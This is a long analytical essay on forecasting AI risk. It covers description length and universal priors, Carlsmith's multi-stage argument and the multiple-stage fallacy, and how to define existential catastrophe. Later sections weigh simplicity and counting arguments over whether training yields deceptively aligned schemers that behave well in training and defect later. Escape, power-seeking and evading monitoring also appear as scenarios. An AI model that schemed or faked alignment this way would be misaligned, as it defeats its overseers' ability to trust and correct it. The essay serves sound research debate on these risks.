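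Some of the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd had expected AI to reach 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. If the solution is correct, that question alone would give a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 in favour of a rival forecaster who had said 70 per cent.

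Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. However, forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment yet.

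These records support the commenter's point that ordinary evidence can distinguish between rival views of how fast AI will improve. Such evidence also led Todd to conclude that he had underestimated the faster trend that began in 2024, and he reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected this. A sceptic whose low estimate of risk depended on slow progress has good reason to raise that estimate.

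But the record is much less informative for a sceptic who expects institutions to keep fast-moving AI under control. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, compare their framework with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and explain why a middle ground between the two is hard to find. They also warn that readers who moved towards their view out of disappointment with GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, may have misunderstood the thesis. Todd reports an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. This is evidence for the scenario's account of speed, but it doesn't test its claims about control of the resulting systems.

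### Agreeing on precursors in advance

The essay's remedy is for rivals to agree on precursors, observable events that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own. They must also agree beforehand whether each event would raise or lower their estimates. Otherwise the pessimist could treat an event as the start of a disaster while the optimist treats it as a useful warning, as with the exploits.

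The size of the update matters as well as its direction, so agreement on direction is not enough. Suppose both forecasters give the precursor a 0.6 probability of occurring by 2030 under the high-risk models and 0.1 under the low-risk ones. If it occurs, it favours high risk by 6 to 1. If it doesn't, its absence favours low risk by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1. If they had agreed on 0.11 and 0.10 instead, they would still update in the same direction but learn almost nothing.

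The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration came close to a trial of this method. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their view of the long-term risk. The institute's *adversarial-collab* data package records what each person would believe after each possible answer. These conditional beliefs are more informative than a single probability because they show how much evidence each person thinks it would take to change their mind.

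By the participants' own forecasts, one of the best cruxes would close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Wording was also a problem. One reader asked whether a question about AI capabilities required a system that could infiltrate secured private computing clusters, which seemed to them far harder than the other criteria. If rivals interpret a precursor differently, they may dispute whether it has happened.

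The 5 per cent figure measures what 22 people expected in 2023 from the questions they had found. Better questions may exist, and people may change their minds more than they predict. Several moderately informative precursors could also together shift beliefs further than any one of them could. If each had the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and they were independent within each model, eight occurrences would bring the optimist to the pessimist's starting probability, given ten-bit advantages on both sides. With five-bit advantages, four would be enough.

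## What has to be described when the object is a future

Forecasters who agree on a reference machine and on how to read the evidence still need an object to describe. K is defined for a single string, so applying it to the world requires writing out a complete history as a string. A scenario such as "AI causes human extinction" covers a vast set of histories, with different systems, dates and chains of events, and the scenario's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those histories.

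One can still measure the length of the shortest rule that separates members of the set from non-members, but that length is weak evidence about the set's probability.

### A hundred coin tosses

A fair coin tossed 100 times can produce about 1.3 × 10^30 sequences, all equally likely. "All heads" is a very short description, but only one sequence satisfies it, so its probability is 2^-100. "Between 40 and 60 heads" is a little longer, and more than 96 per cent of the sequences satisfy it.

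A scenario and its negation have almost the same description length, because a program that recognises one will recognise the other if its two answers are swapped, which takes only a few bits. If a scenario's probability were 2 to the power of minus its length, "AI causes human extinction" and "AI does not cause human extinction" would both be very unlikely, but their probabilities must add up to 1.

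A short description of an event can still be informative after the event has happened. Gurevich and Passmore discuss an example in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, in which a man organises a state lottery and his wife wins it. In a fair draw her ticket is as likely to win as any other. But "the organiser's wife" is short enough that someone could have written it down before the draw, so her win is a reason to doubt that the draw was fair.

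The same reasoning applies to the coin. Suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance, before any flips, that the coin had two heads. The probability of 100 heads is then about one in a million, and anyone who sees them should favour the two-headed coin over the fair one by about 10^24 to 1. The short description helped by suggesting a different law for the coin. If the coin is fair, 100 heads is still as improbable as any other sequence of 100 flips.

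### Many histories from the same laws

*A Lower Bound on the Probability of Skeptical Scenarios* compares the lengths of two programs for a complete history. A program could list the position of every particle at every moment, or it could contain the laws of physics and the initial conditions and compute the rest, which would be far shorter. The post assumes that the laws and initial conditions determine everything that follows.

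Forecasters' models involve chance because nobody knows the present state exactly. A program based on such a model needs extra bits to specify which possible history occurred. The best code uses -log2 p bits for a history of probability p, as with the codewords for the horse race.

Suppose the laws and the present state take 10,000 bits to describe, and the model gives history A a probability of 1/16 and history B a probability of 1/1,024. Singling out A takes four more bits and singling out B takes ten, for totals of 10,004 and 10,010. The six-bit difference favours A by 64 to 1, the same ratio as the model's probabilities, so it is no further reason to doubt B.

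A history could have a much shorter program than the model implies, as a run of 100 heads does in coin flipping, but this is rare if the model is right. Program length therefore adds something new mainly when the futures come from different laws or starting conditions. People who disagree about AI accept the same physics and almost the same account of the present. But they differ over some general claims, such as how training shapes a system's goals, and the lengths of those claims could matter. Which claim is shorter would still depend on the choice of machine.

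One must also decide whose history the string records. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, points out that in Solomonoff's method the program has to output the forecaster's own observations. It must contain the laws of nature plus a pointer to the forecaster's place in the universe. *A Lower Bound* puts such a pointer at 175 bits: 60 for the second in cosmic history, 80 for the star and 35 for the person. Extinction fits this method badly because the forecaster's observations would stop. One would instead have to predict the record of some instrument that kept running.

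The same post uses its pointer, rounded up to 200 bits, to argue that any scenario you can think of is at most 200 bits more complex than the standard scientific picture. A program could simulate the universe up to the moment when you think of the scenario, then read it out of your brain. But the program would print only a thought, such as "AI causes human extinction", so the argument limits the complexity of the thought but not of a history in which it comes true.

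### Three claims about length

Someone who calls a prediction about AI too complicated to be likely may be relying on the conjunction rule, the length of an argument, or the length of a program.

The conjunction rule says that "A and B" is never more probable than A alone. It holds for every probability distribution, but people often violate it. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which 68 per cent of subjects thought President Reagan more likely to support unwed mothers and also make a certain spending cut than to do one of the two. The rule cannot be used to rank "a misaligned AI escapes and disables the power grid" against "governments sign a treaty and enforce it", because it only compares a scenario with a more detailed version of itself.

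A long argument is weak only if each step is doubtful and the conclusion depends on all of them. Even then, the probability that every premise holds is a lower limit on the probability of the conclusion, which may be true for some other reason. A long argument may also consist of separate reasons for the same conclusion, each of which strengthens it. A sceptic who distrusts any case for doom longer than two sentences ignores these differences.

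Adding content to a claim can shorten its description but can't make the claim more probable, so program length can even rank two claims in the opposite order from the conjunction rule. For example, "all 100 tosses are heads" implies "tosses 3, 17, 22, 58 and 91 are heads", so it can't be more probable. With a fair coin, the probabilities are 2^-100 and 1/32, but the claim about all 100 tosses has the shorter description.

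### Whether doom or safety is the long chain

Sceptics about AI risk often say that catastrophe requires a long chain of events: somebody has to build a powerful system, it has to have the wrong goals and escape control, and everyone has to fail to stop it. Rob Bensinger replied that ruin is disjunctive (any one of many failures would be enough) and safety is conjunctive (many things must all go right).

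Bensinger did not consider this decisive, and gave the example of NASA, whose rockets usually fly even though every launch depends on many things working at once. If a rocket has 10,000 essential parts and each works independently with a probability of 99.9999 per cent, the launch succeeds 99 per cent of the time. We can therefore infer little from the number of conditions an outcome requires unless we also know how likely each one is.

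He also expected that if we drew a plan at random, weighted by length, from all those that would achieve some superhuman technical feat, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. This claim is about the total weight of a set of plans, so it doesn't confuse a short description with a probable event. But nobody has calculated what share of the weight belongs to lethal plans, or whether the result holds in any existing formal language, as Bensinger asserted. Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems face similar problems.

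The best-known attempt to put numbers on the chain is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divides the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
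3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the probabilities gave about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. Small changes to the probability of each premise can produce an increase of this size. If all six premises had the same probability, raising it from 61 to 68 per cent would raise the total from 5 to 10 per cent.

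Nate Soares, another researcher on AI risk, thought that splitting the argument into stages had itself lowered Carlsmith's estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he observes that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to choose probabilities near one half. With n stages, this pushes the combined probability towards 1 in 2^n, or about 1.6 per cent for six stages and 12.5 per cent for three. Soares's own estimate was 77 per cent with a three-stage version of Carlsmith's argument and 69 per cent with the six-stage version. He had predicted that more stages would give a lower number. He guessed the stage probabilities quickly, to the nearest five points, so the eight-point drop illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it precisely.

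### Stages that share a cause

Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2 per cent chance. Trump's win does not by itself refute that forecast, but Yudkowsky also identifies a mistake in the reasoning. In a passage that *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, he says that the probability of each later stage has to assume that every earlier stage has happened, and that forecasters tend to forget how much they would have learned by then.

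Multiplying probabilities is always valid if each one is conditional on the events before it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be fragile or robust. In a fragile world, each of six failures has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and in a robust one each has a 10 per cent chance. Each failure therefore has an initial probability of 50 per cent, and multiplying these figures gives 1.6 per cent. But once one failure has happened, the world is probably fragile, so the second has a probability of 82 per cent, the third 89 per cent, and the rest about 90 per cent each. The correct probability of all six is 27 per cent, about 17 times the first estimate.

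Carlsmith agreed that such common causes matter, and suggested general incompetence and a fast, concentrated take-off in AI capabilities as possible examples. He doubted that they link all the stages, since the technical difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when powerful AI arrives.

A disjunctive argument can also overestimate a probability if it ignores common causes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of the error Yudkowsky identified, in which someone lists many routes to an outcome and combines their probabilities into a large total. Ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a total of about 40 per cent. But if every route requires an AI to evade monitoring, and the chance of that is only 10 per cent, the total cannot exceed 10 per cent however many routes are listed.

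### Regrouping the same futures

Soares's remedy was to write survival as a chain of conditions too. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises the related concern that asking how to avoid catastrophe, instead of how to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, may bias risk estimates downwards.

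Carlsmith replied that humanity could survive without all three of Soares's conditions. If humanity is certain to survive when all three hold, and has a 30 per cent chance when any of them fails, its overall chance is 46 per cent, about double Soares's figure.

Carlsmith also held that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness" which a good breakdown should capture. Being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, requires several unrelated events. But many outcomes can be described as either a chain of events or a list of alternatives, depending on how someone groups the possibilities. An example is a set of six futures, exactly one of which will happen.

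| Future | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds powerful AI | 20% | Safety |
| People build it and it is aligned | 20% | Safety |
| It is misaligned, but people contain it | 30% | Safety |
| It is misaligned and escapes from its developer | 10% | Catastrophe |
| It is misaligned, and criminals steal and release it | 10% | Catastrophe |
| It is misaligned, and a government gives it control of weapons | 10% | Catastrophe |

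A sceptic can say that catastrophe requires people to build powerful AI (80 per cent), the AI to be misaligned (75 per cent of those cases), and containment to fail (50 per cent of those). That gives a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and three separate ways to be safe. A pessimist can reach the same estimate by saying that we are safe only if the AI does not escape from its developer (90 per cent), criminals do not release it (89 per cent of the remaining cases), and no government gives it weapons (87.5 per cent of those). The chance of safety is then 70 per cent, but the argument now lists three separate ways to fail.

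The sceptic and the pessimist are both right about the same table, and their choice of chain makes no difference as long as they take each probability from it. If they had no table and guessed 50 per cent for every link, the sceptic would put catastrophe at 12.5 per cent and the pessimist at 87.5 per cent. A forecaster can guard against this by estimating the probability through both chains and revising the links until the answers agree. The objection that one story has more steps is not a reason to prefer either answer. It also has no bearing on program length, because regrouping histories doesn't change any individual history or the program for it.

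### Events that no finite record can settle

A perfect list of histories would be of limited use to forecasters who couldn't tell which ones count as catastrophes. Carlsmith defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and others speak of its permanent loss. The essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* points out that permanent loss means there is some time after which recovery never happens. If history has no end, observers could never confirm such a loss, because recovery could always begin the next year, or rule one out, because it could still lie ahead. A different definition would change what they could establish.

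| Event | Can observers confirm it? | Can they rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a million people are alive on 1 January 2100 | Yes | Yes |
| The population falls below a million at some time | Yes | No |
| The population falls below a million and never recovers | No | No |

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves finds the same difficulty without using any theory of computation. She imagines an AI-assisted dictatorship that takes over the world and seems very likely to last. Anyone judging it soon afterwards could not be certain that it was permanent. Greaves also notes that humanity will eventually die out in any case, if only because the universe will run down, so permanent loss, taken literally, happens in every history. People fear that it will come too early, and defining "too early" requires a date or a comparison.

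Predictions about "for ever" can also behave oddly even when short-term predictions are sound. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study a universal predictor that is given a long run of zeros, one for each day the sun has risen. Its probability that the zeros will continue for ever approaches 1. But suppose each zero is preceded by a bit from a black box with no known connection to the sun. For some sequences of these bits, the probability that the sun always rises, given the bits as they arrive, is zero, yet the probability that it fails to rise the next day still approaches zero.

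A simpler example shows how both can be true. If the chance of failure on day n is 1/n, it shrinks toward zero, but the chance of getting from day 1,000 to day 1,000,000 without a failure is only one in a thousand, and the chance of never failing is zero. If the daily chance is 1/n^2 instead, the chance of never failing after day 1,000 is 99.9 per cent. Bauwens and Kuznetsov caution that no program can generate the troublesome sequences, and that any computable source of bits has zero probability of producing one. Their result concerns permanence in principle and is not evidence that real forecasts go wrong in this way.

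### The trade-off between error and length

The essay argues that permanence makes any precise probability of doom a "structural illusion". To estimate such a probability by simulation, a forecaster needs a classifier, a program that reads a simulated history, outputs "doom" or "not doom", and stops. Because it must stop, it can read only a finite part of the history.

The proof turns this against the classifier. Run it on some simple history until it gives a verdict, then continue the history so that the verdict is wrong, with endless recovery after "doom" or endless loss after "not doom". The classifier has already stopped, so it misjudges the completed history. A program can construct that history from the classifier's own code and a few instructions. If K(C) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier, the misjudged history takes at most K(C) + c bits, for some constant c,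 and the universal prior gives it a weight of at least about 2^-(K(C) + c). The total weight of the classifier's mistakes can't be smaller than this:

error ≥ 2^-(K(C) + c).

Halving the minimum error requires making the classifier at least one bit longer. The essay concludes that forecasters must accept an ambiguous definition, a long one that depends on their own framework, or a mixture of the two.

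The inequality is correct if the event depends only on the endless future, but the minimum error it guarantees is tiny. With a classifier of 1,000 bits and a constant of 100, the minimum is 2^-1,100, or about 10^-331. An error below one in a billion requires a classifier of only about 30 bits minus the constant, which is less than four characters of code. A real classifier may do much worse, but the theorem doesn't show that it must. The essay claims that a simple classifier will misjudge "a vast number" of simple futures, but the proof shows only one misjudged history.

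The essay also argues that the extra bits must be random and that no computation can supply them. It says that to classify every history of up to n bits correctly, the classifier must contain n digits of a version of Chaitin's constant, a number that encodes which programs halt. The proof wrongly assumes that knowing which programs of up to n bits halt determines the first n digits. There are so many longer programs that together they can change much earlier digits. The argument can be repaired by asking about programs that halt only if Chaitin's constant exceeds a given value, which recovers all but about 2 log2 n of the digits, up to an additive constant. For n = 1,000 the loss is roughly 20 digits, so the conclusion nearly stands. But the difficult histories are deliberately built to encode questions about halting, and they aren't why estimates of AI risk differ.

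Ordinary choices of definition matter far more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, for example, the sceptics gave a much higher estimate when the question covered a broader set of harms over a longer period.

### Using a date

A dated, observable definition avoids the theorem. Whether fewer than a million people are alive on 1 January 2100 depends on a finite stretch of history, so a classifier can read that far and classify every future correctly. But a deadline isn't enough if the definition still refers to permanence. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many readers would live to see his claims confirmed or refuted. Those readers could check whether AI systems had caused $1 trillion of damage, but not whether the disempowerment in his fifth premise was permanent.

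A definition that uses a date may miss what people care about. Greaves describes a dictatorship whose leaders have secretly used AI to make their rule permanent, while everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow them. The population might be normal in 2100 even though the future was already lost. The opposite mistake would be to count a population crash as a lost future when the population later recovers fully.

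Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Observers can apply this definition without waiting forever, but they need probabilities to do so. Suppose the threshold is half the expected value, and a permanent dictatorship would destroy nearly all of the future's value. If a dictatorship takes power, a forecaster who gives it a 95 per cent chance of being permanent will say an existential catastrophe has occurred, and one who gives it a 30 per cent chance will say it has not. Greaves also considers using objective chances from a theory of how societies behave, but forecasters who disagree about AI would probably disagree about that theory too.

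It may be better to keep the observable event separate from the judgement about permanence. A forecaster might give a 10 per cent probability to a population crash by 2100, 80 per cent to permanent loss after such a crash, and 5 per cent to permanent loss without one, which makes the overall probability of permanent loss 12.5 per cent. People alive in 2100 could check whether the crash had happened and score the first estimate, but they would still have to argue about the other two.

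## Simplicity arguments about the goals that training produces

The description length of a goal inside a computer system is easier to measure than that of a whole future, because someone could in principle write the goal out as a program. Training is also a physical process that produces some goals more often than others, so the claim that it favours short programs can be true or false. The choice of reference machine is therefore no longer arbitrary. The right machine, if one exists, gives each program the probability that training produces it.

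Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually starts from random parameters and improves them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to improve performance on the training task. Many different settings may perform equally well, but training is more likely to produce some than others, a tendency called its inductive bias. Several well-known arguments about AI risk use simplicity to predict what that bias will favour.

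### How many bits human values take

The argument from the complexity of value has two premises:

1. A goal that matches human values takes many bits to specify.
2. If nobody steers training towards a particular goal, each bit needed to specify that goal halves the chance that training produces it.

It follows that a system whose goals nobody deliberately set is unlikely to share human values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) cite defenders of the first premise in computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics, including Yudkowsky.

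The argument assumes a description language with nothing about people built in, such as any ordinary programming language. If human values take a million bits to describe in one such language, they can't be short in another, because translating between the two adds only a few thousand bits. They would be short only in a language that already contained most of human values. Nobody has proved that the figure is anywhere near a million, because lower bounds on K are hard to prove. But evolution and culture could have shaped human values in a great many ways, and a full description has to specify what actually happened.

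The simplicity argument is a good reason not to expect human values by accident, but it has much less force for a language model that has learned from human writing and from millions of corrections. Once a model has learned the concepts people use, describing a goal in those concepts may take little more than a pointer to them, as in the libraries that Ebtekar and colleagues describe. Developers supply information as well. A yes-or-no judgement of a model's answer carries at most one bit, but a million judgements could carry up to a million bits. The argument also doesn't identify the goal such a model would have instead of human values, since any single rival goal with an equally long description is just as improbable.

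### Separating values from errors

A system might acquire the missing bits by watching people and inferring what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show why simplicity can't guide that inference. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Behind the policy lie a reward function, which scores actions by how much the person values them, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Their argument is as follows:

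1. An observer sees only the policy, and every planner and reward function that together produce the policy predict it equally well.
2. A few short operations turn any such pair into an absurd one that produces the same policy.
3. Some absurd pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair of all.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is much longer, because it contains detailed information about biases.

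An observer who prefers short descriptions will favour an absurd account of what a person wants. For example, a woman might set her alarm for six every morning because she wants to get up early, then sleep until eight.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but weak in the face of comfort | Getting up early is good | She makes a mistake every morning |
| Produces her behaviour whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
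| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she wants |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | -1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |
| The sensible but weak planner, with its response to reward reversed | Getting up early is bad | Her wants are reversed, and so is the way she acts on them |

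The absurd pairs are short because they can be built from the shortest pair of all with little extra code. Running the shortest pair's planner on its reward function yields the policy, and a few more instructions wrap the policy in any of the three pairs in the middle of the table. If those steps take c bits, each of these three pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest. The pair in the last row needs only two minus signs, which cancel out.

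Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this depends on the language, since someone could design one with the reasonable pair built in. They therefore call a language c-reasonable if none of their operations adds more than c bits, and prove their results for all such languages. This requires only that minus signs and simple searches have short programs, which is a much weaker requirement than agreeing on one machine.

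They leave the size of c to intuition, though, and c appears in an exponent. If c is 20, an absurd pair could count as "among the simplest" even if the prior odds favoured the reasonable pair by a million to one. The case against simplicity therefore depends heavily on the last premise, that the reasonable pair is much longer, which they offer only as a conjecture. Their evidence for it is fairly persuasive. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of this bias has to specify how strong it is in every case and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In another study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so people may disagree about what counts as an error even with a complete record of behaviour.

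The argument about the pair with everything reversed doesn't depend on the conjecture. That pair differs in length from the reasonable pair by a few bits at most, and which of the two is shorter could depend on convention. Economists usually write goals as rewards to maximise, while engineers often write them as costs to minimise. A language built for costs could make the reversed pair slightly shorter, but that wouldn't be evidence that people want the opposite of what they value.

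More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem that, whatever a system does, its loss is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function consistent with its evidence.

However, people often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that come from neither observation nor simplicity. A machine with those assumptions built in might well pick out the reasonable pair, but its designer would have supplied the crucial information, much as the designer of the shortcut machine supplies its favoured string.

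### The case that deceptive models are simpler

Developers usually train a system to perform tasks, without first inferring anyone's values. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that this may produce a schemer even if the training task is a perfect test of what the developers want, because a schemer would also behave well in training to serve its later purposes. Since behaviour in training can't distinguish a schemer from aligned systems, Hubinger compares how much information each kind of system would need.

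| Kind of model | What its goal has to specify | Computation while running |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Everything the developers want | Least |
| Corrigibly aligned | A reliable way to find out what the developers want | Slightly more |
| Deceptively aligned | Any long-term goal | More, to work out that good behaviour serves that goal for now |

His simplicity argument has four premises:

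1. Training ends with the simplest algorithm that performs well, whatever route it takes.
2. Every algorithm that performs well needs the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan.
3. The algorithms therefore differ in length only through their goals.
4. An aligned model's goal becomes longer as the developers' wishes become more complex, but a deceptive model can have the shortest long-term goal there is.

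If the developers' wishes are complex enough, training will then produce a deceptive model. Hubinger is unsure of the first premise, though he leans slightly towards it, and he gives a separate argument for the case where the route training takes matters. He accepts that a preference for fast algorithms would count against deception, but he expects developers to move away from that preference because it harms performance on new data. He doesn't know whether deception's advantage in simplicity is closer to 10 bits or 10,000.

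The second premise makes the fourth harder to defend. If every successful model already knows what the developers want, an aligned model needs only a pointer (an instruction to pursue something described elsewhere in the network), not a second copy of that information stored as a goal. Hubinger replies that a pointer may be hard to get right. A duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother has a very short pointer, but the pointer fails if a human raises the duckling. A model might similarly pursue whatever a certain person says or a certain computer records, and be right in most situations but not all. A pointer that never fails could take many more bits.

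Hubinger measures a model's simplicity by the length of code needed to write down its algorithm, but doesn't specify the programming language. If an aligned model had to spell out everything the developers want, its code might be so much longer than a misaligned model's that it would still be longer in another language. If it needs only a good pointer to what they want, the difference could easily be smaller than the amount of code needed to translate between languages, and the aligned model might be simpler in another language.

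### How much a simpler goal could save

Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines the argument in detail. He says that people who make it are often vague about what "simplicity" means and why gradient descent would select for it. One possible measure, which he calls re-writing simplicity, is the length of the program needed to express a network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Another, parameter simplicity, is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm.

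Carlsmith mostly measures simplicity by counting parameters, because they are a limited resource that training has to allocate. An algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks, which may raise performance. Counting parameters avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language, but the network's design then acts as the reference machine. The same algorithm may need 50 parameters in one design and 500 in another. The choice of reference machine is less arbitrary than it is for Turing machines, because engineers have built a particular network, but the result may not carry over to the next design.

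He also warns against defining "simpler" as "more probable", because simplicity would then give no independent reason for a prediction. People who call schemers' goals simple may mean only that there are many such goals and training could easily produce one. Each of those goals might still be complicated.

Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a schemer's simpler goal could save. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, had on the order of a trillion parameters by his estimate. If at most 1 per cent of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999 by leaving honesty out of its goal, or about one millionth of the network.

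Even this figure is too high, because a schemer still has to understand honesty to fake it. Carlsmith therefore considers how much information it takes to point to a concept the model already has. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it isn't clear that someone who understands both needs more information to pursue one than the other. If a model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer could save about 50 parameters by having a goal with a very short label, or one part in 20 billion of the network.

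Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the saving may be very small. He measures the saving as a fraction of the network's storage, which doesn't show how much it changes the probability that training produces a schemer. If training produced each algorithm with probability 2^-L, where L is its length in bits, an algorithm 50 bits shorter than another would be about 10^15 times as likely, no matter how large the rest of the network was. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to assume some relationship like this between simplicity and probability, but does not assume it himself. Settling the question would require finding out how much more likely gradient descent is to produce an algorithm that saves one parameter.

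Carlsmith says he can't tell when the constant from changing the language matters in comparisons of code length. It does matter if the schemer and the aligned model differ by at most 50 bits, as estimated, because even Tromp's very short interpreter for Brainfuck takes 829 bits. Which model is simpler could therefore depend on which reasonable language is used.

Carlsmith raises three further problems. A schemer has to reason about when to behave well and when to defect, and that ability may need extra parameters, so goals may not be the only source of the difference in length. The comparison also depends on the training task. Hubinger and others have suggested that "minimise the error in predicting the next word" is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which makes Hubinger less worried about models trained only to predict text. Finally, simplicity may explain why networks learn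 true patterns in data, since patterns in the world tend to be simple, but this explanation doesn't extend easily to goals, because the world contains no true goal for a model to discover.

If training selected strongly for simplicity and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up pursuing hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts that it would. One could reply that training makes some goals easier to represent, such as those involving coins, but it would do the same for the developers' intended goal. Strong selection for simplicity could also give a model less reason to scheme. If training keeps simplifying the model's goal after it begins to scheme, the goal won't survive, so scheming would do little to protect it.

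### Counting goals

Another argument for expecting schemers is based on how many possible schemers there are. Carlsmith presents a version he calls the strict counting argument. An episode here is the period of activity over which training scores a model.

1. A very wide range of goals that reach beyond the episode would lead a model to scheme, and so to score well.
2. A model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to score well.
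3. More of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training tends to produce the more numerous kind.

The conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer. The argument doesn't use a reference machine, but it does need a way to list the possible models and weight each one. Changing the list can change the answer, just as changing the machine can. If the list has one entry for every object a schemer might want to maximise, most entries will be schemers. If it has one entry for "schemes" and another for "doesn't scheme", the odds are even.

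Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same strict counting argument falsely predicts that training will nearly always produce networks that overfit. A network overfits if it does well only on the cases it was trained on, and generalises if it also does well on new cases. Many more functions overfit than generalise, because an overfitting function can give any answers on new cases.

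Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that answer all 992 training problems correctly has about 430 million digits, and the share of them that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Yet the network learned to generalise. Neural networks can also overfit, and they describe some that researchers deliberately trained to do well on the training data and no better than chance on new data.

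They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The rule works for coins and dice because people design them to have equally likely outcomes. Elsewhere, it gives contradictory answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities.

Carlsmith defends a looser version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone finds a reason against it. If Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we don't know his tastes, it is reasonable to take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. This is still reasonable if we learn that he recently played golf, even though the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses.

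As the example shows, counts can be informative when nothing else is known. But counting works better for restaurants than for goals, because people agree on what counts as one restaurant and most restaurants need customers to stay open. Nobody has a comparable list of the goals a network might acquire, or a reason to think that training produces each of them about equally often. The strict version of the premise that training favours the more numerous kind of goal therefore fails, while the looser version supports some concern but doesn't establish a probability.

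### Counting programs instead of functions

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger objected to counting functions and proposed counting programs instead. He would pad each program with arbitrary bits to the same length, which gives short programs more weight, as in the padding argument for the universal prior.

Suppose the 992 training problems in the overfitting example are drawn at random. A program that gets fewer than half of all addition problems right has a chance below 2^-992 of getting all 992 right. Under this rule, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1, so the expected total weight of the bad programs that pass is also below 2^-992. If a correct program for addition takes 300 bits, its weight is 2^-300, which is greater by a factor of about 2^692. Weighted counting therefore predicts that a learner will generalise, and this holds on any machine where addition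 takes well under 992 bits.

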